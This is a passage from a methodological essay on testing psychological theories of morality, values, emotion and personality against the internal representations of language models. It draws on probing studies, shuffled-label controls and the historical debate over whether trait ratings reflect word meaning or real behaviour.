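Only one of the six non-moral concepts was emotional: sentiment, the difference between positive and negative text. The comparison therefore can't show whether emotional concepts resemble one another. The control needs several upsetting topics that involve no wrongdoing, such as illness, grief, storms and spoiled food, each with matched neutral sentences. Emotion would be enough to explain what the moral directions share if the directions for these topics also had an average cosine of about 0.26, but it would be an unlikely explanation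 if the average stayed close to 0.013.

Yu and colleagues checked sentiment with VADER, which scores a text by its words from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). Loyalty scenarios averaged 0.21, authority scenarios −0.19 and breaches of social convention 0.01. The researchers concluded that a single negative direction was unlikely to explain the foundations. But the loyalty scenarios describe disloyal acts, so their positive average suggests that the scores reflected friendly words rather than how upsetting the acts were.

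If the shared part turned out to be emotion rather than harm, that would also be awkward for dyadic morality. Schein and Gray include negative feeling among the ingredients of moral judgement, but they say it can't distinguish immoral acts from merely unpleasant ones. Changing a baby's dirty nappy is disgusting but not wrong, and they think this is because it harms no one.

### A result that would divide the theories

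Schein and Gray's own list of disagreements is a good place to look for a better test. Their 2015 SPSP post, *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, asks whether judgements of harm differ from other moral judgements and whether people see harm in supposedly harmless taboos. Researchers could ask both questions of a language model.

Researchers would first need a direction for perceived harm that doesn't depend on the foundations. The made-up verbs suit this because "gished" has no connection with loyalty, authority or sanctity. They could contrast sentences in which someone intentionally gishes a victim who suffers with sentences in which the act is accidental or the other person laughs. Matched sentences about suffering without an agent, such as a child crying in a storm, would help separate harm from emotion.

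The next step would be to score supposedly harmless violations on this direction, along with acts that are just as strange but permitted. If burning a flag in private scored no higher than burning an old curtain in private, the model would not be representing the flag-burning as harmful, which would count against the dyadic account of the model. A higher score would fit dyadic morality, but it could also fit Moral Foundations Theory, whose proponents accept that people often imagine a victim after deciding that an act is wrong.

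The most informative step would therefore be to remove the harm direction from the model's activations and see whether its moral judgements change. The formula that removes the overlap between two personality directions can also remove the harm direction.

Suppose the model normally calls 90% of both care violations and sanctity violations wrong. If removing the direction for harm lowered both figures to 50%, judgements about sanctity would depend on harm as much as judgements about care do, as dyadic morality predicts. If the figure for care fell to 50% but the figure for sanctity fell only to 88%, the model could condemn sanctity violations without relying on harm, as Moral Foundations Theory predicts. Researchers would also have to try removing random directions and the direction for emotion, to check that the effect was specific to harm.

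Dyadic theorists could object that a direction based on crying victims is too narrow, because their definition of harm includes damage to souls and to society. The objection is fair if they raise it before the test is run. Both sides would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as harm and how large a drop each theory predicts.

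## Ranking theories that make different kinds of prediction

Two theories' fit scores are comparable only if the theories make predictions about the same items. The Big Five concerns traits and Schwartz's theory concerns values, so a correlation of 0.6 for the Big Five and 0.5 for Schwartz's theory would not make the Big Five the better theory. Even theories about the same items can make predictions in different forms, and the form alone can raise or lower a score. Linguists had this problem in 2020 when they compared two ways of analysing sentences.

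### Tall trees and short trees

Dependency grammar represents a sentence as a tree in which every word except the root attaches to another word, called its head. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly. In "the dog has chased the cat from the room", UD makes "chased" the root and attaches "room" to it. A rival scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), gives more prominence to function words, making "has" the root and attaching "chased" to "has", "from" to "chased", and "room" to "from". The longest path down from the root has two links in the UD tree and four in the SUD tree.

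Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, asked which scheme better matches the internals of two early language models, BERT and ELMo, in 13 languages. They fitted two linear mappings, B and C, to the activations h so that

|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² ≈ number of links between words i and j

|C hᵢ|² ≈ number of links between word i and the root.

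They combined the two estimates into a tree and counted how many words it attached to the correct head. In BERT, UD scored 3 percentage points higher at the seventh layer and 4 points higher with a weighted average of all layers. The gap exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese, but UD had no such advantage in Basque, Turkish or Finnish.

UD's advantage in a language correlated at 0.82 with how much taller the SUD trees were, and Kulmizev and colleagues think that height largely explains the preference. The preference may therefore not show that the models had learned a grammar like UD's. Taller trees seem harder to read off the activations with a linear mapping, but they are not harder to learn in general, since parsers built by training BERT further attached 89.9% of words correctly with UD and 89.6% with SUD.

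Height may not be the whole explanation either. SUD trees are much taller in languages with many separate function words, which are also the languages where the two schemes disagree most. Korean words often include what English would express with a separate function word, so the two schemes produce nearly the same trees for the Korean data, with average heights of 3.9 and 4.1. Neither scheme could therefore fit the model much better than the other. Thirteen languages are too few to separate the effect of height from the effect of disagreement.

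Research on parsers does not settle which style of analysis is better. *A Systematic Comparison of Syntactic Representations of Dependency Parsing* (2025) replaced some of the constructions in Universal Dependencies with alternatives from the literature and trained parsers on each version. The alternatives did not consistently improve results, and scores varied considerably between languages.

### One theory, many scores

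Psychological theories also differ in structure. Schwartz's circle of 20 values makes unusually detailed predictions, with a predicted similarity for each of 190 pairs. Abootorabi and colleagues kept these predictions fixed and varied how they extracted the model's directions. Their main score is a rank correlation, which measures whether pairs closer on the circle also tend to be more similar in the model. They also calculated an ordinary correlation, a correlation with the theory's families and larger groups of values, and the difference in average similarity between pairs from the same family and pairs from opposing groups.

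Four of their methods contrast answers that express a value with value-neutral answers. Three others adjust a direction until adding it makes the model choose the desired answers. Their baseline averages the raw activations over the answers that express each value. The table gives the rank correlations for two base models.

| Source of the directions | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.24 |
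| Three methods that optimize the answers | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| Four methods that contrast answers | 0.27 to 0.51 | 0.31 to 0.50 |
| Difference of means, one of those four | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The same theory therefore scores from 0.03 to 0.51 in the same model. The best score for Qwen also fell from 0.51 to 0.33 in the version tuned to follow instructions. For the difference of means in Llama 3.1 8B, the paper reports 0.50 in its comparison of methods and 0.37 in its comparison of models. A gap of 0.1 between two theories means little unless researchers test both on the same directions.

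Abootorabi and colleagues assume that the circle is correct and use it to judge the methods. That is reasonable for their purpose, but nobody could then use the winning method to test the circle, because it was chosen for producing one. Their p-values, some below 10⁻¹³, are also too small, because they were calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent. A Mantel test would avoid this problem.

Part of the fit may arise because the same texts served as examples of several values. Nearly all the examples came from a collection of about 9,300 arguments that annotators had labelled with one or more values. The collection yielded 25,500 examples, so an average argument illustrated nearly three values. If people often express benevolence and universalism in the same argument, the directions for those two values will be similar partly because they come from the same texts. When the researchers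 favoured arguments with a single label, the best method's score in Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31 and the raw score from 0.22 to 0.12. They attribute some of the drop to the different mix of texts. Only about half of the new examples had a single label, so texts with several labels could still account for some of the remaining fit.

The study also tested whether the circle predicts the effects of steering. The researchers steered the model towards each value in turn and measured how often it chose answers expressing each of the other 19. With the contrast methods, the effect tended to decline with distance around the circle. In Qwen, the correlation between distance and this decline was 0.33 to 0.83 for those methods and 0.08 to 0.20 for the methods that optimize answers. This is some evidence that the circle describes what the directions do as well as how they are arranged, though the result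 partly follows from the geometry, because steering with two nearly identical directions must have nearly identical effects.

### Predictions that a theory does not make

Moral Foundations Theory has no equivalent of the circle. In an appendix, Abootorabi and colleagues write that the theory defines six foundations without specifying how they relate, apart from the division into individualizing and binding groups. They therefore calculated a single number from the similarities:

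separation = average within groups − average between groups.

The difference of means gave a separation of about 0.10 in both models, while raw activations gave less than 0.002. These separations can't be compared with the circle's correlation of 0.51, because a separation is a difference between two averages, while the correlation measures agreement over 190 graded predictions.

The separation of 0.10 is also hard to interpret on its own. The average separation across all divisions into groups of the same sizes is exactly zero, so 0.10 is above average. But there are only 15 ways to divide six foundations into a pair and a group of four, so even if the theory's division ranked first, the p-value would be 1/15, or 0.067.

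Reblitz-Richardson treated the same division as a prediction of the theory and found no evidence for it, but grouped the foundations differently, placing fairness and liberty with care. Abootorabi and colleagues used a newer version of the theory that splits fairness into equality and proportionality. They placed equality with care, and proportionality with loyalty, authority and purity. The theory's defenders need not accept either grouping, so a poor fit would count more against the grouping than against the claim that there are several foundations.

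A researcher could turn the groups into a similarity matrix, with 1 for pairs in the same group and 0 for all other pairs, and calculate a correlation. The score would then be on the same scale as the circle's, but a coarse prediction can score well for reasons that have little to do with its content. If a model contained a perfect circle of 20 values, a theory that only sorted them into four groups of five neighbours would have a correlation of 0.62 with it, which is higher than the circle scored in any of the real models.

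### Opposed values that point the same way

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, trained a probe for each of Schwartz's ten basic values in Llama-2-7b-chat. Values from the same larger group had similar directions, as the theory predicts, but so did some opposed values, such as security and self-direction. The researchers concluded that language models don't replicate the human value system.

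That conclusion may be too strong. They calculated the similarities without centring the directions, and every probe compared people acting on a value with people acting against it. If the first kind of text sounds more purposeful or more approving, all ten directions will share that quality, and even opposed values will look alike. A positive similarity between security and self-direction therefore counts against the circle only if it is higher than the similarity of an average pair.

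Centring would remove the shared quality, but it would also create negative similarities, which favour a theory that predicts opposition over one that predicts only unrelated groups. Researchers who compare two such theories should report the results with and without centring.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, found that the circle appears in only part of a model's representation of values. For each of the ten values, they extracted one direction from the model's ordinary answers and another from its answers when prompted to prioritize that value. They then split each pair into a line for what the two directions had in common and a perpendicular line along which they differed. The ten common lines formed a rough circle, but the ten perpendicular lines did not.

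The missing circle is not strong evidence against Schwartz's theory, because the differences between the prompted and ordinary directions seem to concern obedience more than values. Subtracting each ordinary direction from the prompted one gave ten vectors with an average cosine of 0.476, so prompting added something similar for each value. Steering along the average of these vectors made models more likely to follow harmful instructions. But the prompts included definitions from Schwartz's theory, so the theory's literature could also have influenced what the vectors have in common.

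### Shuffled circles

Han and colleagues measured the match with Procrustes analysis, which rotates and rescales one set of points to bring it as close as possible to another. The result is an R², where 1 is a perfect match. They repeated the analysis with random directions and with the model's own directions after shuffling their value labels.

| Comparison with Schwartz's circle | Common lines | Random directions | Shuffled labels |
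|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.707 | 0.558 | 0.556 |
| Ten values, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.170 |
| Ten values, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.167 |
| Ten values, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.165 |

The first two rows show that raw scores can be misleading. In the same model, the four-group version of the theory scores 0.71 and the ten-value version scores 0.29. But four points are easy to rotate into place, so the four-group version scores 0.56 even with shuffled labels. The four groups beat shuffled labels by 0.15 and the ten values beat them by 0.12, so the two versions do about equally well by that measure.

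At the level of ten values, the real labels did better than shuffled ones in all three models, but the models' directions did clearly better than random ones only in Qwen2.5-7B. Random directions may do better than shuffled labels because random directions spread out evenly, which suits a circle, while the models' directions form clusters. The results support the order of the values more clearly than they support a circular shape.

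Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, used a randomly ordered circle as a control for a different purpose. They trained a classifier to detect 19 of Schwartz's values in sentences and tried to improve it by penalizing mistakes according to their distance around the circle. Their measure of error fell from 0.134 to 0.131 with the true order, but fell further, to 0.127, with a random one. In any order, the penalty discourages the classifier from giving weight to wrong values, which probably explains the small improvement. Without the random circle, the researchers might have credited the improvement to Schwartz's theory.

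They also used the circle after training, to choose sets of labels that fit together. This time only the true order made a clear difference, lowering a measure of incoherence from 0.563 to 0.548. A random order and an order based on how often values occur together both left it at about 0.563. But the measure was based on distances on Schwartz's circle, so a method built on the same circle had an obvious advantage. None of the orders changed accuracy significantly. The study concerns a classifier's output, but the same control would work for internal geometry.

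### What the test items contribute

A pattern in a model's geometry can come from the researcher's list of items. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a base model, Gemma 2 27B, using the same list of 171 emotion words. The main dimension in the model ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and 93 of the 171 words fell on the unpleasant side. The model may have a negative slant, or the list may contain more words for unpleasant emotions.

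Human ratings of pleasantness were available for 161 of the words. Hollowell used them to predict each emotion's position and checked whether the model placed emotions further towards the unpleasant side than predicted. The median difference was only 0.05 standard deviations, in the pleasant direction. The ratings predicted that 101 emotions would fall on the unpleasant side, but the model placed 88 there. Hollowell concluded that the negative tilt came from the inherited word list and not from the model. The median is weak evidence for this, because a standard regression makes the differences average zero, so the median could reveal a lopsided pattern but not a uniform shift. The counts don't suggest a negative slant either.

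The list of emotions also affected which dimensions appeared. With all 171 emotions, the model's second dimension correlated at 0.67 with human ratings of arousal, meaning how activated or calm an emotion is. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with only the 45 emotions that had those ratings, the second dimension no longer matched arousal. So support for a theory that describes emotions by pleasantness and arousal would depend on the list.

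Example texts can introduce a similar bias. When Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o for texts about security, many were about digital and financial security, while the contrasting texts rarely mentioned either. Of the 25 most frequent context words on each side, 22 were not among the other side's 25. A direction derived from those texts might represent online banking as much as the value of security. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each text to express the opposite value in the same setting, which reduced the number of unshared words on each side from 22 to 8.

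### Two theories in one table

The earlier example with four concepts shows why a ranking can mislead even when the scores are comparable. The circle theory had a correlation of 0.92 with the observed similarities and the two-group theory 0.80, so the circle theory won. But the observed table is an exact combination of the two:

observed = 0.4 + 0.3 × circle prediction + 0.2 × two-group prediction.

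For A and B, this gives 0.4 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.6. For A and C, it gives 0.4 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.1. The other four pairs work too.

Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation that each theory explains, 84% for the circle and 64% for the two groups. Together they explain all of it, so the groups account for the 16% that the circle doesn't explain, and the circle accounts for the 36% that the groups don't. Either theory can explain the remaining 49%, because their predictions overlap (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding). Someone who kept only the circle, which fits better, would miss that A is closer to B than to D, because the circle places both next to A.

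The exact match is limited evidence for the formula. The table has only three different values, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the formula has three adjustable numbers, so it could have matched any three values. Another formula gives the same table by starting at 0.1 and adding 0.5 if a pair is AB or CD, or 0.3 if it is BC or DA. This formula uses two different ways of grouping the concepts instead of a circle. The two formulas are equivalent because the circle prediction is the sum of the two groupings minus 1.

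A circle and a set of overlapping groups can describe the same structure. A regression that includes both theories can show that each explains something the other doesn't, but it can't show which description a psychologist should prefer. That depends on what else the theories predict, such as what happens to C when a researcher steers the model towards A.

### The terms of a fair comparison

The items should come from a source that neither theory influenced, such as a dictionary or a frequency list, and their balance matters as much as their origin. If 20 words in a list of 100 trait words are about friendliness, under 4% of all possible pairs contain two friendliness words. With 60 such words, the share rises to 36%. A theory that describes friendliness well and little else could therefore rank below its rival on the first list but above it on the second.

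Before anyone examines the model, supporters of each theory should write down the similarity they expect between each pair of concepts, leaving the entry blank where their theory makes no prediction. A zero would mean that the theory predicts the two concepts are unrelated. The main comparison can then use only the pairs for which both theories make a prediction. The researchers should also decide in advance which layer and extraction method to use and whether to centre the data, because differences in implementation can make studies disagree. In work by Jeong that Hollowell cites, such differences reduced the agreement between studies to a correlation of 0.02 to 0.03. Hollowell adopted every choice that the earlier emotion study had disclosed and did not adjust any of them to improve the match.

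Theories with adjustable parts need a penalty for that flexibility. Shuffling the labels can provide one, as long as the shuffled version can be adjusted in the same ways as the original. For example, suppose a circle theory allows each value to be placed wherever it fits best. After a shuffle, every value can be moved back to its best position, so the shuffled theory scores exactly as well as the original. The original therefore has no advantage, which is the right result because a theory this flexible no longer predicts which values are neighbours. A theory that fixes the order but lets the spacing vary would keep some advantage if the order were correct.

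Shuffling needs enough items to produce a small p-value. Four concepts have only three circular orders and three divisions into pairs, so in the example neither theory could have had a p-value below one in three, even though both fit better than their own shuffled versions. Schwartz's theory has enough items, since twenty values have about 6 × 10¹⁶ circular orders. But both theories could still fit better than their shuffled versions, so researchers would also need model recovery, the simulation method used with brain scores, to learn how often the comparison picks the better theory.

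The final requirement is a human ceiling, the score each theory gets when researchers compare it with data from people in the same way. Abootorabi and colleagues point out that even people's questionnaire answers reproduce Schwartz's circle only approximately, so a perfect score is not a sensible target for a model. They don't report a score for human data. If the human score were 0.55, a model's 0.51 would be close to it, but if the human score were 0.95, the model would be missing much of the structure.

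Expressing each theory's score as a percentage of its ceiling can reverse a ranking. Suppose one theory scores 0.5 in a model and 0.6 in people, while its rival scores 0.6 in the model and 0.9 in people. The rival scores higher in the model, but it reaches only 67% of its ceiling, while the first theory reaches 83%. These percentages measure how much of each theory's success with people carries over to the model. The human scores, which are higher for the rival, are more direct evidence of which theory better describes people.

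## Personality and whether talk about people mirrors people

Most of the data behind theories of personality are people's descriptions of themselves or one another. If these descriptions misrepresent which traits occur together, a language model that matches them will contain the same mistake. From the 1960s to the 1980s, psychologists argued about whether the descriptions were wrong in this way. They built similarity matrices from different sources and measured how well the matrices agreed, a method similar to the one used on language models' internals.

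### Five factors among strangers

In 1963 Warren Norman found five factors in students' ratings of one another. Three years later, Passini and Norman found much the same five factors in ratings by students who had spent less than 15 minutes in the same room, with no chance to talk.

Fifteen minutes of silence reveals little about whether a stranger is responsible or persevering, so the students probably guessed from general ideas about which traits go together. If raters assume that tidy people are also responsible and persevering, their ratings of the three traits will correlate even if tidiness and perseverance are unrelated.

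This doesn't prove that ratings of close friends arise in the same way. People's general ideas about personality might be accurate, because they learn them from those they know well. But raters would produce five factors even if their shared ideas were mistaken, so the factors alone are hardly evidence of how traits go together in people.

### Meaning, memory and behaviour

The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued that these ideas are largely mistaken. According to their systematic distortion hypothesis, people who rate others from memory rely on which words are similar in meaning, not on which behaviours they have seen together. To test this, Shweder and D'Andrade gathered studies that let them compare three similarity matrices for the same kinds of behaviour. The first came from records observers made while watching people, the second from ratings observers made later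 from memory, and the third from judgements of how similar the behaviour categories are in meaning.

Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, give the averages from Shweder and D'Andrade's 1979 review of seven such studies.

| Matrices compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings from memory and similarity of meaning | 0.75 |
| Recorded behaviour and similarity of meaning | 0.26 |
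| Recorded behaviour and ratings from memory | 0.25 |

The formula that controls for word co-occurrence can also control for meaning. It lowers the correlation between recorded behaviour and ratings to

(0.25 − 0.75 × 0.26) / √((1 − 0.75²)(1 − 0.26²)) = 0.09.

This figure is rough because it combines averages from different studies. But it suggests that, apart from similarity of meaning, the ratings carried almost no information about which recorded behaviours occurred together.

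The psychologist Theodore Newcomb had found a similar gap in 1931, in a study of 30 boys at a summer camp. The correlations between five behaviours related to extraversion averaged 0.16 in the observers' records and 0.76 in later ratings. For example, the correlation between talking a lot at the table and loudly expressing delight or disapproval was 0.08 in the records and 0.92 in the ratings.

Shweder and D'Andrade accepted that people differ in stable ways but denied that these differences are organized into the traits people believe in. Shweder compared the belief to magical thinking, in which a remedy seems likely to work because it resembles the illness. He wrote that the ordinary person "confuses propositions about likeness with propositions about co-occurrence likelihood".

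### Whether the records were at fault

Jack Block, Daniel Weiss and Avril Thorne replied in 1979 that counting behaviours is not enough to measure a complex psychological concept, and that the way researchers define a behaviour affects what it correlates with. Shweder and D'Andrade agreed, but said this was irrelevant because they were testing whether memory distorts what people saw, which nobody could tell without simple, direct records.

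Romer and Revelle developed the objection by showing that simple records can hide a real pattern. They used a circle of eight traits, with dominant next to extraverted and opposite submissive. If an observer sees one behaviour for each trait and records a 1 for the trait that fits best and a 0 for the other seven, the correlation between any two traits is about −0.14, whether they are neighbours or opposites. If the observer instead rates every behaviour on all eight traits, from 2 for the best fit down to −2 for its opposite, neighbours have a correlation of 0.67 and opposites −1.

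The researchers tested the effect on eight graduate students, who read 32 sentences about eight imaginary people. One sentence described Rick as self-confident at a meeting. Half the students chose the trait that best fit each sentence, and the others rated each sentence on all eight traits. Afterwards, all the students rated the imaginary people from memory.

| Matrices compared | Best trait only | All eight traits |
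|---|---|---|
| Meaning and ratings from memory | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Meaning and immediate records | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Immediate records and ratings from memory | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The students who chose one trait reproduced Shweder and D'Andrade's pattern, but the others did not. For the others, meaning could have affected memory entirely through the immediate records. If so, the correlation between meaning and memory would be 0.71 × 0.91, or 0.65, which is very close to the observed 0.63.

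The experiment shows that the recording method can create an apparent distortion of memory. It can't show that real behaviour follows the structure of traits, because the students read trait words instead of observing behaviour, and each imaginary person displayed a single trait throughout. Rating every sentence on every trait also lets the meanings of the trait words shape the record. An observer who scores one loud remark as both dominant and extraverted makes the two traits correlate after seeing only one behaviour.

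Some of the original evidence was also weak. In a 1980 study, Shweder and D'Andrade correlated behaviours across only four members of a family. With four people and no ties, a rank correlation can take only seven values, so one person's data could change it greatly.

Random error can weaken the correlations between recorded behaviours even in larger samples. If one day's record of a behaviour correlates with another day's at r, the reliability of an average over k days is

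k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If one day's record has a reliability of 0.2, averaging over 12 days raises it to 0.75. Two behaviours that truly correlate at 0.6 would then show a recorded correlation of about 0.12 after one day and 0.45 after 12. Romer and Revelle cite work from 1979 in which Seymour Epstein found stable differences between people once he had measured enough samples of their behaviour. His finding supports the existence of stable habits, which Shweder and D'Andrade had never disputed, but it doesn't establish which habits go together.

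### What agreement between observers adds

Five factors appear both when people describe themselves and when they rate others. McCrae and Costa count this among the strongest arguments for the five-factor model, and note that studies in the 1960s had already shown convergence across observers. *Universal features of personality traits from the observer's perspective* (2005) extended the evidence to 50 cultures. College students rated 11,985 people they knew well, and the American factor structure was clearly present in most cultures and recognizable in all of them.

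Even strangers' ratings have the same factors, so finding those factors everywhere does not answer Passini and Norman's objection. Agreement between raters about particular people is more informative. Suppose Ann rates how punctual and how organized her colleagues are, and the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.6. If her ratings of punctuality also predict Bob's ratings of how organized the same colleagues are, the link can't exist only in Ann's head. It must come from something about the colleagues, or from a stereotype that Ann and Bob both apply to a visible cue such as a tidy desk.

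*Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (Leising, Borgstede et al., 2025) distinguishes five reasons why ratings of two traits may correlate. In its model, the correlation is the product of the strengths of the causal steps connecting the ratings. The last column uses an assumed strength of 0.8 for every step.

| Reason | Example | Steps | Size of correlation |
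|---|---|---|---|
| A common cause | A brain injury causes both headaches and dizziness | 4 | 0.41 |
| One characteristic causes another | People who get into fights lose their jobs | 3 | 0.51 |
| Shared meaning | "Punctual" and "reliable" both depend on how late someone is | 2 | 0.64 |
| Attitude to the person | Raters find people they like more joyful and less jealous | 2 | 0.64 |
| Response habits | Some raters agree with every statement | 2 | 0.64 |

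Only the first two reasons concern a connection between different characteristics of the person. Those two also involve more steps, so if each step is equally strong, they produce weaker correlations than shared meaning or attitudes do.

Comparing Ann's ratings with Bob's removes the effects of each rater's response habits and personal likes and dislikes. It does not remove the effect of shared word meanings, because both may be judging the same late arrivals. To find out whether reliability is a trait and not just a word, researchers would have to compare different behaviours, such as how late people arrive and how long they keep things they have borrowed. A correlation between those two records would be evidence about people's traits that does not depend on what the words mean.

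### Predicting answers from the wording of questions

If similarity of meaning shapes people's answers, a computer should be able to predict which questionnaire items correlate without seeing any answers. Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues tested this in 2014 with surveys about leadership, motivation and work. Measures of how similar the items were in meaning explained 60% to 86% of the variance in response patterns, except on a personality test, where the method predicted poorly.

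Language models have since improved such predictions. In 2025, Björn Hommel and Ruben Arslan reported training a model to predict correlations between questionnaire items from the wording alone. Its predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.59 for pairs of new items, leaving about 65% of the variance unexplained, and at 0.84 for pairs of whole scales, leaving about 29%. Scales average over several items, which reduces random error and may account for part of the difference.

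These percentages don't separate facts about language from facts about people. The unexplained share includes sampling error and response habits. The explained share may include facts about people, since a language model can learn from text that anxious people often sleep badly, even though "anxious" and "sleepless" mean different things. Hommel and Arslan had also trained their model on correlations from human answers.

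Romer and Revelle noted the same ambiguity in 1984. Similarity of meaning between trait words might predict people's answers because their ideas about personality distort those answers, or because they use the words correctly to describe real differences in personality. A language model that has learned the meanings of trait words will match the answers in either case.

### Impressions of fictional characters

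Geng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a matrix of human impressions, which they built from 77.4 million ratings by 3.4 million anonymous volunteers. After filtering, the data covered 2,000 fictional characters, with a median of 26 ratings for each character on each trait. Matrices built from two random halves of the volunteers correlated at 0.998.

Such high agreement shows that the volunteers' average ratings are stable, but not that they describe real people accurately. Averaging removes most individual response habits and personal dislikes. It doesn't remove the effects of any overlap in the words' meanings, any general preference for heroes over villains, or the choices of the characters' creators. If screenwriters tend to make geniuses cold, intelligence and coldness will go together in the ratings even if they don't in real people.

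Geng and colleagues checked whether near-synonyms explained the match. They linked any two scales whose human ratings correlated at 0.8 or more, positively or negatively, then ignored all pairs within the same cluster. This removed about a fifth of the 73,920 pairs and lowered the correlation from 0.77 to 0.71. The model therefore does more than recognize synonyms. But the comparison kept pairs of words with a human correlation of 0.7, which may still share much of their meaning.

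The direction of the scales can also inflate the correlation between the matrices. Some scales run from good to bad, such as empath–psychopath, and others from bad to good, such as bitter–sweet. Suppose every scale ran from bad to good, and all similarities in both matrices were about 0.5, with small, unrelated variations (a standard deviation of 0.1). The correlation between the matrices would be about zero. Reversing half of the scales would change about half of the similarities from about 0.5 to about −0.5 in both matrices, and the correlation would rise to 0.96. A model that encoded only which end of each scale was good could therefore match the human data very well.

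Geng and colleagues found that the average of the trait directions was small and that subtracting it hardly changed the result. That check can't detect a shared distinction between good and bad, because scales that run in opposite directions cancel out in the average. A better check would be to make every scale run from bad to good and recalculate the correlation.

The model's directions differ along more than a single good–bad axis. A principal component analysis finds the axis along which a set of points varies most, then the axis that accounts for most of the remaining variation. The first axis accounted for 37% of the variation and separated scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant and diligent–lazy. The second accounted for 22% and separated scales such as warm–cold and cruel–kind. Geng and colleagues interpret the two as competence and warmth, which Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues found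 in people's judgements of trait words in 1968. When Geng and colleagues removed the first axis from every direction, the match with the human data fell only to 0.61.

The match also varied between traits, with a median of 0.80 but only 0.10 for Coke–Pepsi and a slightly negative value for androgynous–gendered. The weakest matches tended to involve scales that don't apply to many characters, so they may be due more to flaws in the scales than in the model.

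### Reading a character from dialogue

Geng and colleagues also tested the directions on 256 characters they had not used to construct the directions. They fed the model each character's lines, scored the activations on all 385 scales, and compared the resulting profile with the volunteers' ratings. The median correlation was 0.33, and the correlation was positive for 95% of characters.

The quotations contain almost no trait words, so this is closer to a test of behaviour than the main result is. When the profiles were wrong, the character's way of talking was often misleading. Aladdin's clever talk made him seem studious, but the volunteers saw him as spontaneous.

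Two other explanations remain possible. The model may recognize famous lines, since the researchers built the directions without these characters but could not remove them from the model's training text. Many characters may also have similar profiles, in which case a generic profile would match most of them fairly well. Geng and colleagues tested significance by shuffling the traits, which breaks both generic and specific matches, so the test cannot distinguish between them. Comparing each character's lines with another character's ratings would show how much of the match is specific to the character speaking.

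All these results come from one instruction-tuned model, and the tuning affected which traits the researchers could study. When the prompts named a trait but no character, the model often declined to act out the trait's harmful side, and a third of 54 morally loaded scales yielded too few usable responses. Geng and colleagues expect other models to have the same two axes but have not tested this.

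### Five factors from stories and six clusters from words

Cutler and Condon recovered only three of the Big Five clearly, but Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) recovered all five from newer models in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*. They showed a model many personal stories, asked for an adjective to describe each story's author, and recorded the probability of each of 100 trait adjectives. Five underlying patterns accounted for 74.3% of the variation in these probabilities, and each corresponded to one of the Big Five.

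Both the adjectives and the stories in this study were based on the Big Five. The 100 adjectives came from Goldberg's list of markers for the five factors. GPT-4 wrote the stories in the role of authors with assigned Big Five traits, so the stories differed along those five dimensions by design. If GPT-4 had written as authors who varied in six ways, a sixth pattern might well have appeared. Suh and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that models can recognize the Big Five in a story, but little evidence that models would arrive at five dimensions without help.

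Their results do suggest that the ability comes from predicting text. When they used the five patterns to guess writers' traits, the base version was more accurate than the instruction-tuned version in three of the four pairs of Llama models. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, was 79% accurate before tuning and 71% after.

In *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025) took 2,818 trait adjectives that nobody had sorted into five groups. They used a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers and an algorithm to sort the words into clusters. The six resulting clusters did not resemble a theory of personality. The most cohesive one contained words such as "unlovable", "unattractive" and "incompetent", which suggests that negative prefixes influenced the clustering as much as personality did.

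They then compared these clusters with the Big Five on a million Reddit comments. A single cluster accounted for over 83% of the trait words in most communities, so the clusters barely distinguished the communities. The Big Five gave more varied profiles. Words related to conscientiousness were most common in a community about ADHD, and words related to neuroticism in one about marriage. These differences may reflect what the communities discuss more than what their members are like.

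A numerical comparison was much closer. Bouguettaya and Stuart measured how similar each of 300 questionnaire items was to the nearest category in each system. The Big Five scored 0.312, the six clusters 0.308, and another set of clusters based on the Reddit comments 0.297. The Big Five had two advantages, since the items came from a Big Five questionnaire and the language model had received extra training on text about personality.

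The failure to find a coherent alternative gives the Big Five only weak support, because the clustering method may be unsuited to finding personality dimensions. In the Big Five, "organized" and "careless" are opposite ends of one dimension, but a clustering algorithm can only put them in the same group or in different ones. Bouguettaya and Stuart got similar results with other clustering methods, but a method that looks for dimensions, like the one Cutler and Condon used, would be a fairer test.

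### Why the same traits can give two axes or five

Suppose agreeableness and extraversion correlate at 0.5. Conscientiousness, openness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) correlate with one another at 0.5 too, and no trait in the first group correlates with any in the second. A principal component analysis of these five traits gives axes that account for 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the variation.

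A researcher who looks for a sharp drop in how much variation each axis explains would keep two axes, one roughly social and the other roughly about competence and self-control. Another could keep all five and rotate them to match the original five traits, while describing the same correlations. The groups in this example are invented, but the pattern resembles the one in Qwen, where the third axis accounted for less than 10% of the variation. The sharp drop in Qwen therefore doesn't rule out five meaningful dimensions.

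Geng and colleagues also report a participation ratio of 5.16, which estimates how many dimensions the directions effectively occupy:

participation ratio = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + ...),

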